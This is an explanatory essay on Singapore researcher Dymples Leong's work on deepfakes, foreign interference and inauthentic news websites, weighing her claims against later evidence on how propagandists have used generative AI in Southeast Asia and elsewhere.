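# Dymples Leong on AI and foreign influence operations in Singapore and Southeast Asia

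## Leong's framework and her early case studies of deepfakes

Dymples Leong is an Associate Research Fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. She studies how foreign actors try to sway opinion in other countries while hiding who they are. Part of her work is on deepfakes, which are videos, sound recordings or images made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show something that never happened. Her RSIS staff profile, *Ms Dymples Leong*, lists her subjects as disinformation, influence campaigns, social media and strategic communications.

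Leong has a degree in marketing and management, and she often writes about the commercial side of persuasion. She began in 2015 with commentaries on the Islamic State's appeal to women and its use of the messaging app Telegram. By 2018 she was treating targeted advertising as a national security problem, and in 2020 she and her colleague Teo Yi-Ling treated data brokers as one too. She wrote about deepfakes in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 she and Benjamin Ang, who heads CENS, published two investigations of websites that pose as Singapore news outlets. Leong and Ang (2025) reported in *Blocked but Not Gone* that one of those sites had come back under a new brand. She and Gulizar Haciyakupoglu also edited RSIS's *DRUMS 2025* (2026), which is the record of an October 2025 conference on disinformation and presents the speakers' views rather than the editors'.

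### Why Singapore considers itself exposed

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people, mostly of Chinese, Malay and Indian descent, with four official languages. In *Singapore and Foreign Interference*, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs argues that a small country with an open economy, a diverse population and very high internet use is easy to reach and divide. Many residents follow foreign media and chat groups in English or in their mother tongue, so a foreign government can address one community in a language that other communities do not read.

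The ministry supports this with three cases. During tensions with another country in 2016 and 2017, social media accounts that had been inactive for years began posting commentaries and videos, many in Mandarin, that attacked Singapore's foreign policy. In 2018, during another dispute, anonymous accounts posted a surge of critical comments. Before the 2023 presidential election, commenters on a Chinese video platform called Singapore a "Chinese country" that should have Chinese leaders.

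These examples make the worry understandable, but they are weak evidence. The ministry does not name the countries behind the two online campaigns, and it calls the 2023 comments only a "potential" case. Anonymous accounts might belong to a foreign agency or to annoyed private citizens in a neighbouring country.

### The 2020 framework

Leong's later work with Ang builds on a scheme she devised with five colleagues. In *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia*, Abdul Rahman, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues (2020) try to distinguish between what states accept from one another and what they do not. Their broadest term is influence, the ability to shape other people's preferences. States generally accept soft power, which is influence through attraction, as with films, foreign aid, trade or open ties between universities. Most also tolerate foreign information whose source is clear, such as syndicated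 television, foreign-owned news channels, open advertising, official statements and signed opinion pieces.

Foreign interference occurs when a foreign entity, which need not be a state, acts deliberately, covertly and deceptively, with hostile intent, to disrupt another country's politics or policies. The entity may use secret funding, coercion or hacking. When it uses information, Singapore's government calls this a hostile information campaign (HIC).

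A foreign ambassador in Singapore might publish a signed opinion article in a local newspaper to persuade the public that their government is right in a dispute over shipping lanes. Readers know whose case they are reading and can discount it. The framework counts the article as open information, even though Singapore's ministers may dislike it and respond.

Now suppose the embassy pays a public relations firm to publish the same 800 words under the name of an invented Singaporean columnist. The firm uses an inauthentic news site, which poses as an independent local outlet and has an undisclosed operator, often in another country. Fake accounts share the link, a news aggregator picks it up, and a week later somebody quotes the aggregator. Ang and Leong (2024), in *Inauthentic Local Lifestyle and News Websites and the Challenge for Media Literacy*, call this information laundering, in which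 a claim passes through seemingly unrelated outlets until its origin is hidden and it looks more credible. Although the text is the same, Singapore would now treat the embassy's operation as an HIC.

So whether the article is true does not determine how to classify it. Abdul Rahman and colleagues count "biased information" among the materials of an HIC, along with crowds of fake accounts that create the illusion of a widespread opinion. Whether AI was used to write the article does not determine its classification either. An ambassador who drafts it with generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request) and then signs it has not hidden who is speaking. A campaign can also be covert when humans write all of it. AI may make covert campaigns cheaper or more convincing, but finding out whether it does requires evidence, not just definitions.

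Hostile intent is the hardest element to apply. The embassy in the example wants the same thing in both cases, so an observer has to infer hostility largely from the concealment. That inference is reasonable when a government conceals its own political articles, but much weaker when a marketing company conceals who owns its websites because press releases look better on what seems to be a newspaper.

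One of the authors' cases also fits poorly with the requirement of covertness. In 2015 Huang Huikang, then China's ambassador to Malaysia, told ethnic Chinese Malaysians in Kuala Lumpur's Chinatown that China would not "sit idly by" if anyone violated the rights of Chinese citizens and businesses. Although he spoke publicly and under his own name, critics accused him of interference, and the Chinese government later apologised. Evidently, people do not always tolerate open attempts at influence, especially when a diplomat appeals to one ethnic group in another country.

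Abdul Rahman and colleagues grant that the definitions are fluid and that one state's interference may be another's ordinary diplomacy. In their view, a government that applies the label of interference too freely damages its foreign relations and may lead citizens to think it is restricting their speech. They also record activists' fears that governments will use the charge against domestic critics. But they think a government that is too lax leaves its politics open to foreign money. They recommend that each state define its red lines in advance so that foreigners and citizens know what they are. Singapore's parliament set out its own in the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA) in 2021.

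The wording has since loosened a little. Ang and Leong (2024), in *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites and the Risk of Hostile Information Campaigns*, keep the scheme but borrow another RSIS report's definition of an HIC as "covert or coordinated" attempts by malign actors to manipulate public sentiment and harm national interests. Read literally, the "or" would include a coordinated campaign that is entirely open, which the 2020 test would not count as an HIC.

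AI companies and social media platforms mostly use a broader term, influence operation, for an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, usually while hiding its source. The organiser may be domestic and may want only money. A company can therefore expose an influence operation in Singapore without showing that foreign interference took place there.

Because concealment matters so much, someone has to identify who is behind the material. Ang and Leong investigate websites through open-source research, searching public records such as domain registrations, server addresses and company registers. As a remedy, they would start with pre-bunking, which means warning people about a manipulation tactic before they encounter it, and use the law once there is more evidence.

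### Deepfakes, shallowfakes and ethnic division

Leong turned to synthetic media in *Deep fakes and Disinformation in Asia* (Leong, 2022), a 27-page chapter in Filimowicz's academic collection *Deep Fakes* (2022). The published abstract only outlines her argument. In it, she writes that governments everywhere worry about deepfakes, but that Asia has particular cause because its populations are multi-ethnic and multi-religious. She promises a survey of influence campaigns in Asia and elsewhere, a discussion of shallowfakes, and remedies, which the abstract does not name.

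A shallowfake is a cruder edit that needs no AI. Someone cuts a sentence out of a speech, slows a clip until the speaker sounds drunk, or puts a new caption on old footage of a riot.

The reasoning behind the ethnic point is presumably that a fake video of one community desecrating another's place of worship can start a fight before anyone has checked it, and the correction may circulate in a language that the angriest viewers do not read. A fake video of a minister taking a bribe, by comparison, mainly hurts the minister. Gamage adds that platforms may handle such ethnic material badly because they moderate on the assumption of stable institutions, strong legal systems and fairly uniform expectations about speech. This applies only partly to Singapore, which is diverse but has a strong state and enforces its laws.

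Later evidence supports Leong's concern about division more than it supports a concern about AI itself. Sahana Udupa, a media anthropologist in Munich, said at the 2025 conference reported by RSIS that some current AI fakes are "socially shallow" and easy to debunk, and that they gain traction when they tap a powerful story people already believe. Some of the fakes she described combine AI with low-tech editing and real phone footage. CIVICUS (2025), an alliance of civil society groups, similarly concluded that the feared "deepfake election" did not materialise in the 2024–2025 election cycle, though cheapfakes (another name for shallowfakes), synthetic media and algorithmic amplification together continued to erode public trust. This evidence suggests Leong was right to include shallowfakes in the chapter, since an old clip with a false caption can have the same effect as a deepfake if it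 fits what the audience already believes.

### Deepfakes as a commercial service

Leong's fullest statement on the subject is *Deepfakes and Disinformation Pose a Growing Threat in Asia*. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asia-Pacific affairs, published it in March 2023. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, carries the full text.

Leong starts with Wolf News, a fictitious news outlet. In late 2022 Graphika, a company that tracks influence campaigns, found videos of AI-generated presenters reading its news. The videos promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, with items on gun violence in the United States and on the need for China and the United States to cooperate. Leong considered it new for a state-aligned campaign to use deepfake technology to invent people, but she did not think the campaign had worked. The presenters' narration was jerky, the English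 was full of mistakes, and hardly anyone saw the videos because the accounts promoting them were also fake.

Leong saw deepfakes as a growing threat because they were becoming easier to obtain. The campaign had created its presenters with a service from Synthesia, a commercial provider. Such companies sell mostly to customers who want entertainment or training videos, and that legitimate demand pays for better tools, which propagandists can then use without any technical skill. Leong expected firms to start offering deepfakes for hire, perhaps as a "cottage industry", with a suite of services for clients who wanted to mislead people. She also expected operators to combine fake faces with text from GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, which had then been public for less than four months.

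Leong worded these forecasts as possibilities, and their direction looks right so far. At the 2025 conference, Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's threat analysis centre, described "AI-first actors", well-resourced groups that build influence operations around generative AI and make content for corporations, political groups and states. He also said that the quality of their output was still questionable and that AI remained hard to use convincingly.

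Leong's older cases mostly concern still images. In 2019 Facebook removed a network that, by her count, had 900 pages. People in Vietnam largely managed the network, which had links to the Epoch Media Group, a far-right American media company. Most of its accounts posed as Americans and used AI-generated profile photos. In another case, 14 Twitter accounts with AI-generated faces promoted Chinese 5G equipment in Belgium.

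The faces came from a generative adversarial network. In *Deep Fakes*, Maher (2022) describes its two parts, a generator and a discriminator. The generator learns from a large stock of photographs and produces new images, while the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator improves as it tries to fool the discriminator. An investigator may be able to trace a stolen profile picture to its real owner through an image search, but a generated face has no owner to find. Leong stresses this advantage, and it is a real one, though investigators still caught both influence networks.

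Her remaining political case comes from the 2020 Delhi assembly election in India, when manipulated videos of Manoj Tiwari, a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party, went out to 5,700 WhatsApp groups and, by her figure, reached around 15 million people. Although her article is about a threat in Asia, this is the only one of the four cases with an Asian target, and it was part of a domestic campaign in which she names no foreign actor. Politics was also not the main use of the technology when she was writing. She notes that pornography made up 96 percent of the deepfake videos online in 2019.

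Singapore's best-known deepfakes also fall outside the 2020 scheme. RSIS's *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024), a commentary by colleagues of Leong's, describes a doctored television interview in which Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, seemed to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. This fraud might erode trust in what leaders say on screen, but the 2020 scheme uses "interference" only for a foreign entity's deliberate attempts to disrupt politics or policy.

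Leong discusses two kinds of remedy, the first of which is regulation. She points to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would oblige creators to disclose deepfakes. She also cites Chinese rules that require labels, require companies to know the identity of the person shown, and prohibit deepfakes that the state deems harmful to national security or society. Such rules fit her argument about supply, because if propagandists buy from companies, regulators can try to stop them there. But the rules are hard to enforce once operators can run free software on private computers, and people running a covert campaign have no reason to label their own work.

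The second remedy is education, above all in what she calls visual literacy. She argues that people overestimate how well they can spot a false image, and that existing media literacy lessons should address this. Advice to listen for jerky narration would have exposed Wolf News but will be useless against better avatars. Expert analysis may not settle disputes either. Khoo (2026), in *Political Deepfakes and the Fragility of Authority in Malaysia*, recalls a 2019 video that allegedly showed the Malaysian minister Azmin Ali in a same-sex encounter. Forensic specialists examined it, but their findings did little to end the political argument. Teaching people to ask who published a video and who is behind the publisher will probably stay useful for longer. Leong and Ang took up that question in 2024.

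### How far a collection of cases can go

Leong gathers cases here that others have published, which is a good way to establish that a tactic exists. The Wolf News case alone proves that a propagandist can get a synthetic newsreader from an ordinary commercial supplier.

Such a collection cannot show how common the tactic is, because it includes only cases that somebody caught and there is no count of the campaigns that did not use AI. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, so the poor quality of Wolf News might mean that deepfake propaganda was poor in 2022, or only that better examples went unnoticed.

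The effects of deepfakes are even harder to measure, as the Delhi figure shows. WhatsApp then limited groups to 256 members, so 5,700 groups could hold at most about 1.5 million people. The figure of 15 million must include many people who were assumed to have received the videos through forwarding. Even an exact count would show only how many people might have received the videos, not whether they changed any voter's mind.

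Population surveys can fill some of this gap. Ahmed and Bee, in *Social Media and Deepfakes*, use survey data from seven Asian countries to examine which demographic, political and cognitive factors make people vulnerable to deepfakes. For Singapore, Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore told the 2025 conference that one in three respondents had regularly come across AI-manipulated content in the run-up to that year's general election. She offered three possible reasons why the share was not higher: campaigners may have held back, a 2024 law on election advertising may have deterred them, or some fakes may have been too convincing for voters to recognise. If the third reason is right, the survey missed the fakes that matter most.

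## Tracing websites that pose as Singapore news outlets

In their two policy reports of October 2024, Ang and Leong tried to find out who runs several websites that look like Singapore news outlets. They searched public records, starting with a site's domain name, such as zaobaodaily.com, which leads to the IP address, or numerical address, of the computer that holds its pages. Public databases show when a domain name was registered, sometimes who registered it, and which other names lead to the same address. A page's source code shows where its pictures come from and which advertising or visitor-counting accounts it uses.

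A shared advertising or analytics account number is much stronger evidence that two sites have the same owner than a shared IP address. An advertising or analytics account normally belongs to a single customer, but a hosting company can put thousands of unrelated customers on the same machine.

### The Haixun network

Ang and Leong first examined five sites. Two, zaobaodaily.com and singaporeinfomap.com, pose as Singaporean. The others, jakartapost.org, malaydaily.org and turkishdaily.org, pose as Indonesian, Malaysian and Turkish. Most of the names imitate those of real newspapers. For example, zaobaodaily.com resembles Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's largest Chinese-language daily, and jakartapost.org resembles the Jakarta Post, whose real site is thejakartapost.com.

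Both Singaporean domain names were registered on 30 June 2020, nomination day for that year's general election, though Ang and Leong found no evidence that the timing was deliberate. The other three were registered within one week around New Year 2020. All five led to the same address in Hong Kong.

Ang and Leong found a better lead in the source code of zaobaodaily.com, which showed that some images came from a server called 02100.vip. The server's registration record names Shanghai Haixun Technology, a Chinese public relations company, and the server shares an address with two of Haixun's own websites. Spreadsheets on the image servers listed zaobaodaily.com and singaporeinfomap.com among the sites that used their content. Chinese company registers name a Zhu Haisong as Haixun's shareholder, legal representative and manager, and the same name appears in the domain records. Ang and Leong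 call this last link circumstantial because it assumes that both sets of records refer to the same man.

In *Pro-PRC “HaiEnergy” Information Operations Campaign Leverages Infrastructure from Public Relations Firm*, written for the American cybersecurity company Mandiant, Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra (2022) had already found 72 sites in 11 languages that took images from the same server. They named the campaign HaiEnergy. Ang and Leong applied the same test to add the five sites, none of which is on Mandiant's list, to the known network.

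These sites mostly publish advertising. Commercial articles made up 64 percent of the content on malaydaily.org, which the report misprints here as malaydaily.com. Ang and Leong do not state how many articles they counted. Haixun sells packages that place a client's press release on many sites at once, including one for Southeast Asia in "high quality English". Venus DAO, a company, announced that more than 100 media outlets had promoted it, and its list included both Singaporean sites.

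### Propaganda or bulk copying

Some of the remaining articles are political. One on singaporeinfomap.com alleged that the United States was using Malaysian activists to turn Malaysia against China over Xinjiang. Another, on malaydaily.org, attacked Zambia for co-hosting a democracy summit with the United States. Others dismissed the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory or criticised Guo Wengui, an exiled businessman and opponent of the Chinese Communist Party.

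Mandiant regards such material as a campaign in China's political interest. Ang and Leong also offer an innocent explanation. A Shanghai company that needs cheap news to put around its advertisements might copy Chinese state media in bulk, and the copied articles would naturally criticise the United States and China's exiles. Some of the articles fit this explanation well. Two pieces on jakartapost.org about China's ties with Southeast Asia credited and linked to China Daily, a state newspaper, which someone trying to hide the source would be unlikely to do.

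Bulk copying cannot explain everything Haixun has done elsewhere. In 2022, Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra found HaiEnergy sites promoting what they suspected were forged letters about Adrian Zenz, a researcher on Xinjiang, but they could not yet tell whether Haixun knew of the campaign on its servers. Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023) then reported in *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services* that an account they attribute to Haixun had hired freelancers on Fiverr to promote the campaign's content, including paying an influencer to post a video about China's "victory" over COVID-19. A firm that only wanted filler would have no reason to pay for this promotion.

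The same report describes two small, apparently paid-for protests in Washington in 2022, which HaiEnergy accounts then publicised. Ang and Leong quote a commentary from the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, that attributes the financing of the protests to Haixun, and they add that Mandiant reported this too. But Serabian and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence that Haixun paid the protesters.

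Later research is consistent with both motives. *Baybridge. Anatomy of a chinese information influence ecosystem* (Charon, 2025) confirms that Zhu is an owner of Haixun and describes him as a marketing theorist who has lectured government agencies on public opinion. But packages for foreign audiences make up less than 2 percent of what Haixun offers, and nearly all the rest are for readers in China. Charon also found bad translations, no sign of an editor, and pro-Kremlin articles beside cheerful stories about Chinese harmony. He wonders whether some of the people involved mainly want official money. Google's investigators consider a link to the Chinese government likely because several such firms publish consistent pro-Beijing content and behave alike, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

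So Haixun has probably taken part in political campaigns, but that doesn't mean the five sites in the Singapore report were part of one. Ang and Leong found no forged letters or hired promoters there. In *How a Network of Inauthentic Websites Could Be a Threat to Singapore*, a shorter commentary published the same month, Ang and Leong (2024) say they did not detect the networks they studied being used in a hostile information campaign against Singapore. They worry that somebody could rent the network for one later.

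### SeaPRwire and the newswire connection

The second network is easier to see, because its members advertise it. The sites voasg.com, todayinsg.com and singaporeera.com all state on their home pages that they belong to the media network of SeaPRwire, a press release distributor. Someone created all three on 16 June 2022, and they share an address. (The summary of the report by Ang and Leong names a partly different set, which includes lioncitylife.com and singapuranow.com. The main text ties those to the first three through a second shared address.)

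SeaPRwire is much harder to identify. Its website gives a Singapore location, but Ang and Leong found no business of that name in Singapore's company register. Its Fiverr listing places it in China. Press releases name Alexa Zhang as chief operating officer, while a LinkedIn profile lists "Tan CG" in that role. This looks evasive, though a firm can trade under a name other than its registered one.

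Commercial articles made up 74 percent of the content on singaporeera.com. World news, such as reports on the war in Ukraine, appeared mainly in Chinese and was often copied from Chinese media, while the press releases were mostly in English. Ang and Leong again allow that a company based in China may simply have used the free news that was easiest to find.

Ang and Leong's case for treating the network as risky depends mostly on Times Newswire, a press release service with which SeaPRwire has announced a strategic partnership. Three outside investigations had already come across Times Newswire, including one by Mandiant, which found HaiEnergy articles on it, and one by South Korea's intelligence service. In a November 2023 report, which Ang and Leong know partly through the Yonhap news agency, the intelligence service exposed 38 fake Korean news sites and linked them to two Chinese firms,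 Haixun and Haimai. The sites reposted local journalism without permission and posed as members of the Korean Digital News Association. Some also reposted material from Times Newswire.

The third investigation is *PAPERWALL* (2024) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It identified at least 123 sites posing as local outlets in 30 countries. The sites mixed anonymous attacks on Beijing's critics with press releases and stolen local news. The attacks often disappeared after a while. Ninety-eight of the sites linked to Times Newswire.

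The Korean investigators had blamed Haimai for 18 Korean-language sites, apparently because Haimai sold article placements on them. But Citizen Lab found three other companies selling placements on sites in the same network, so selling placements did not prove that a company ran the sites. Citizen Lab attributed the network to Haimai only after finding that the two oldest sites used the same Google advertising account as Haimai's official website.

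No comparable evidence connects SeaPRwire to a political campaign. Neither Mandiant nor Citizen Lab could establish who ran Times Newswire, and Citizen Lab thought it might be an independent service that several campaigns used. Press release companies often form partnerships with one another. The announcement also quotes a marketing chief from "Newswire", the name the Korean report gives to a distributor, but Ang and Leong concede the word is too generic to prove anything.

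Later official findings strengthen the suspicion a little. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Ten Inauthentic Websites Blocked for Potential Threat* (2024), seven sites with words such as "Singdao" and "Lioncity" in their names carried the same content as a foreign newswire that appears to have run hostile campaigns in other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network* reports that Google links Times Newswire to a group of four Chinese firms that includes Haixun and Haimai. This shows where the articles came from, but whoever runs SeaPRwire may still be only a customer or reseller.

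Few people seem to read these sites. Most of the PAPERWALL sites had too little traffic to appear in the database Citizen Lab consulted, and some of the busier ones averaged about 50 visitors a day. Ang and Leong reply that fake accounts or careless influencers could amplify a site quickly. That is true, but most of the site's reach would then come from those accounts and influencers.

### Alamak.io

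Ang and Leong began the second policy report by comparing the ownership and writers of four sites that mix Singapore news with lifestyle articles. Mothership, The Independent and The Online Citizen had known owners and named their writers. Alamak.io, whose name is a Singaporean and Malaysian exclamation of dismay (roughly "oh no"), had no known owner and named the writers of only a handful of articles.

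In November 2023, Alamak.io had only about 2,700 visits a month, compared with 7.4 million for Mothership. The Online Citizen still drew 212,100, although it had published its last article in early September. Alamak.io had no advertisements and asked for no subscriptions, so Ang and Leong could not tell who paid for it or why.

Technical records show that the site was created on 24 March 2023, used an address in Germany in April, and later moved to one in Jõhvi, a town in Estonia. The Estonian address was also used by 5plus1.ru, the website of a Russian communications agency called 5+1 Media. The agency says that graduates and teachers of the Russian foreign ministry's university founded it in 2018, and it lists political and government projects among its past work.

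This is a good lead but does not identify an owner. The agency may run Alamak.io, may have built it for a client, or may only share a machine with it. Ang and Leong found that a language school in Singapore used the same name servers as Alamak.io, which shows how easily unrelated sites can share infrastructure. They also found code from Yandex, a Russian search company, and inferred that the site's pictures came from Yandex. That inference is doubtful because the code counts visitors and does not show where an image came from.

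The report first mentions four signed articles but later lists five by title, all by Nikolay Kudashev, then Russia's ambassador to Singapore. They appeared between June 2023 and May 2024 and covered Russian culture, the Second World War and Russia's relations with Southeast Asia. Official Russian accounts on X shared them under his name, so they are almost certainly genuine.

Under the 2020 framework, a signed article by an ambassador is open information. The problem is the site that published it, because readers would assume the ambassador was contributing to a small Singaporean publication. If Russians ran the site, he was closer to publishing the article himself. Ang and Leong could not show that Russians ran it, and they conclude only that the site deserves further observation.

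### Why a 98 percent score is weak evidence

Ang and Leong ran some of the unsigned articles through ZeroGPT, an online tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. An article on a visit to Russia by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, scored 98 percent. So did reports on water cannon in the South China Sea and on visa-free travel between Singapore and China, and a piece on Chinese coffee shops scored 97. Ang and Leong say these scores strongly suggest that AI wrote the articles.

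Such a number is weaker evidence than it looks. Detectors measure statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. Language models tend to write predictable prose, but so do news agencies, translators and people working in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the essays as AI-written, though they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. They also missed much AI-written text after the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the wording more literary.

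Even with a much better detector, the chance that a flagged article is AI-written would depend on how many of the site's articles are. A detector might flag 90 of every 100 AI-written articles and 10 of every 100 human-written ones. If half of a site's articles are AI-written, nine in ten flagged articles will be AI-written. If only one in ten is, half of the flagged articles will be. To interpret a score for Alamak.io, it would also help to know how often ZeroGPT gives 98 percent to ordinary news reports written by people. Ang and Leong's comparison included three sites suitable for checking this, but they report no scores for them.

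Even so, their conclusion may well be right. The Straits Times' *How 10 blocked websites masquerade as authentic Singapore news sites* found that Alamak.io had lifted articles from local media, including CNA and The Straits Times, and had probably paraphrased them with AI. The Ministry of Home Affairs also judged most of the articles likely to be AI-written, but it does not explain how it decided. Comparing the articles with the originals is the better method, because it can prove copying whether a person or a program changed the words. AI would help explain how a site without visible income or staff could keep publishing, but an entrepreneur could use it in the same way as a foreign agency.

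### How ordinary news gets past the S.U.R.E. checklist

Singapore's National Library Board teaches a four-step checklist called S.U.R.E. Readers check the source, understand whether they are reading fact or opinion, research the claim elsewhere, and evaluate it for bias. The checklist works well on a site full of vaccine conspiracy theories. Ang and Leong went through the steps to see how well they would work on a site that publishes mostly accurate local news.

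A reader who checks Alamak.io's report on visa-free travel, for instance, will find the same story on CNA. The report consists of accurate facts and has no obvious bias, so the site seems reliable, and a few years of similar articles would make it seem more so. After checking one article, the reader is unlikely to check every later one.

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, one of those articles falsely alleged that Singapore had let other countries conduct biological warfare research on its territory. A reader who checked this claim might find that it was false. But the checklist only helps if the reader becomes suspicious when they encounter a false claim, and the harmless articles make this less likely.

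Networks of sites also complicate the research step. Ang and Leong point out that when dozens of sites repeat a story, they seem to corroborate one another, and that people tend to believe what they see repeatedly. Someone who follows the library's advice and looks up a claim from zaobaodaily.com may find it in what appear to be Malaysian, Indonesian and Turkish papers, and become more confident in it without good reason.

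The checklist was partly useful. Ang and Leong first became suspicious of Alamak.io by following the instruction to check an author's qualifications and publication history. To get further, they needed address lookups and registration records, which few people will consult to check an article about coffee shops. They also warn that many anonymous websites are innocent. This is partly why they want researchers to expose sites like Alamak.io publicly, so that readers don't each have to investigate alone.

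### The return as Asianews.io

On 22 October 2024, Singapore ordered internet providers to block Alamak.io. Three days later, someone created Asianews.io. Leong and Ang noticed the new site and described it in their June 2025 commentary. The site's oldest article was dated 30 March 2023, about 19 months before the site existed.

According to RSIS's *ANNEX*, which sets out the technical evidence, Asianews.io used the same Estonian address as Alamak.io and 5plus1.ru. It also had the same account number for Yandex Metrika, Yandex's visitor-counting service, and contained copies of old Alamak.io articles, including the ambassador's.

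The account number is the most important evidence here, much as the Google advertising account was for Citizen Lab. Someone else who copied Alamak.io's pages wholesale might have copied the number by accident, but would be very unlikely to have also chosen the same server in Estonia within three days of the block. Leong and Ang conclude that the operators appear to be the same. This is by far the most secure finding in the Alamak.io investigation, though it doesn't establish who the operators are.

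Asianews.io focused less on Singapore and more on Southeast Asia as a whole. Leong and Ang saw nothing on the site that was hostile to Singapore or broke Singapore's laws. They think the block prompted a rebranding and that blocking the ten sites seems to have stopped the people behind them from targeting Singapore directly.

That is plausible for Alamak.io, but one successor is weak evidence about the other nine. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Six inauthentic websites blocked for potential threat* (2026) describes five more sites, including singaporeheadline.com and nanyangweekly.com, from a network that Google and Mandiant flagged. All five were created on the same day in March 2021. Four carried election news during Singapore's 2025 general election campaign, and most of those four had been largely inactive until the campaign began. Ang and Leong had warned that such networks might become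 active at election time. However, the ministry reports no false election stories on these sites and says most of their Singapore coverage came from mainstream media.

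## Whether reported campaigns show AI changing scale, cost and targeting

In the 2024 policy reports, Leong makes direct claims about generative AI in only a few sentences, all written with Ang. In the report on news networks, they write that site owners can use generative AI to create large amounts of convincing and varied content, which fake accounts or readers can later amplify. In the report on Alamak.io, they add that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had found actors using its tools to gather and analyse data on potential targets.

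These claims are about what operators can do. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have since described campaigns that allow a partial test of whether AI has changed what operators achieve. The evidence is fairly good on output, weaker on cost, and weakest on whether AI-assisted targeting works.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on scale comes from DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and that Ang and Leong mention as a precedent. Its operators had ties to Russia and used it to launder invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after its operators began using AI in September 2023. Until then, the operators had copied articles word for word from a few outlets, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlet's name with DCWeekly's.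 From 20 September, they had an OpenAI model rewrite the articles. The researchers could date the switch because traces of the model's instructions sometimes remained in the published text.

Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before the drop as their baseline to avoid overstating AI's effect.

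They then took ten articles on the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods moved readers towards the author's view. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. So the operators got more propaganda of roughly the same quality.

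This is a single site with nothing to compare it to, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else in the operation may have changed at the same time. It is also unclear where the extra output came from, since copying and pasting already took very little effort. The published totals imply that the site was posting some 70 or 80 articles a day before it used AI. Part of the gain may have come from choosing articles faster, because the operators also had AI score candidate articles for importance, according to the leaked notes.

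The rewriting also meant that a search for a sentence from DCWeekly no longer led to the original article, and it let the operators give mainstream reports the slant they wanted. This matters more for Ang and Leong's argument, because a site posing as a real newspaper needs this disguise more than it needs more articles.

Wack and colleagues also conclude that AI widened the site's range of subjects, but one of their measures is poorly suited to showing this. They sorted the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and a mixed one scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55 percent increase that the researchers call almost double. But this average measures the mix of topics within articles rather than the range across the site. A site that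 published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would average zero. The wider set of outlets that the operators drew on after the switch is better evidence for the conclusion.

### Amplification is harder than production

A more recent case looks even more like the networks that Ang and Leong described. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes about 70 fake local news sites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operators used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic thinks they worked for any client who paid.

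The network also amplified its own content with a matching X account for each site and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. Even so, most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people.

DCWeekly's false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts spread much more widely. According to Wack and colleagues, tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress. It probably spread further because people with real followers shared it. Ang and Leong do count influencers and ordinary readers among the possible amplifiers, but an operator cannot make these people share a story at will. Their warning that fake accounts can rapidly amplify such sites "at any time" therefore looks too strong.

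### AI presenters on TikTok

Video reached larger audiences in Southeast Asia. *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026), an investigation by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, found about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. Together they had more than 3 million views, an average of about 6,000 each.

The 500 came from a slightly larger set. According to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026), CNA examined more than 550 videos that at least 30 accounts posted between October 2025 and June 2026, and judged nearly 90 percent of them false or misleading. AI had generated or altered over 98 percent of them, and almost all featured a female presenter.

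The scripts mixed real news with made-up claims. One video falsely claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had travelled to plead with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port. Others blamed slow development in Malaysia on policies that discriminate against Malaysian Chinese. This is close to the ethnic division that Leong warned about in 2022.

CNA linked the accounts because they reused the same scripts, voices and faces and posted at similar times. Half shared the same audio tracks, according to The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026). This is good evidence that the accounts had a common producer, but it does not identify that producer and is not evidence that a government was involved. After CNA gave TikTok its findings, TikTok closed two sample accounts for deceptive behaviour.

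CNA found similar material on YouTube. In February 2026, Malay Mail (2026) reported its analysis of nearly 300 Chinese-language AI videos from more than 30 channels. Seven in ten attacked Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and the videos had millions of views. In July, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) described videos that used the likeness of the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba and together had more than a million views.

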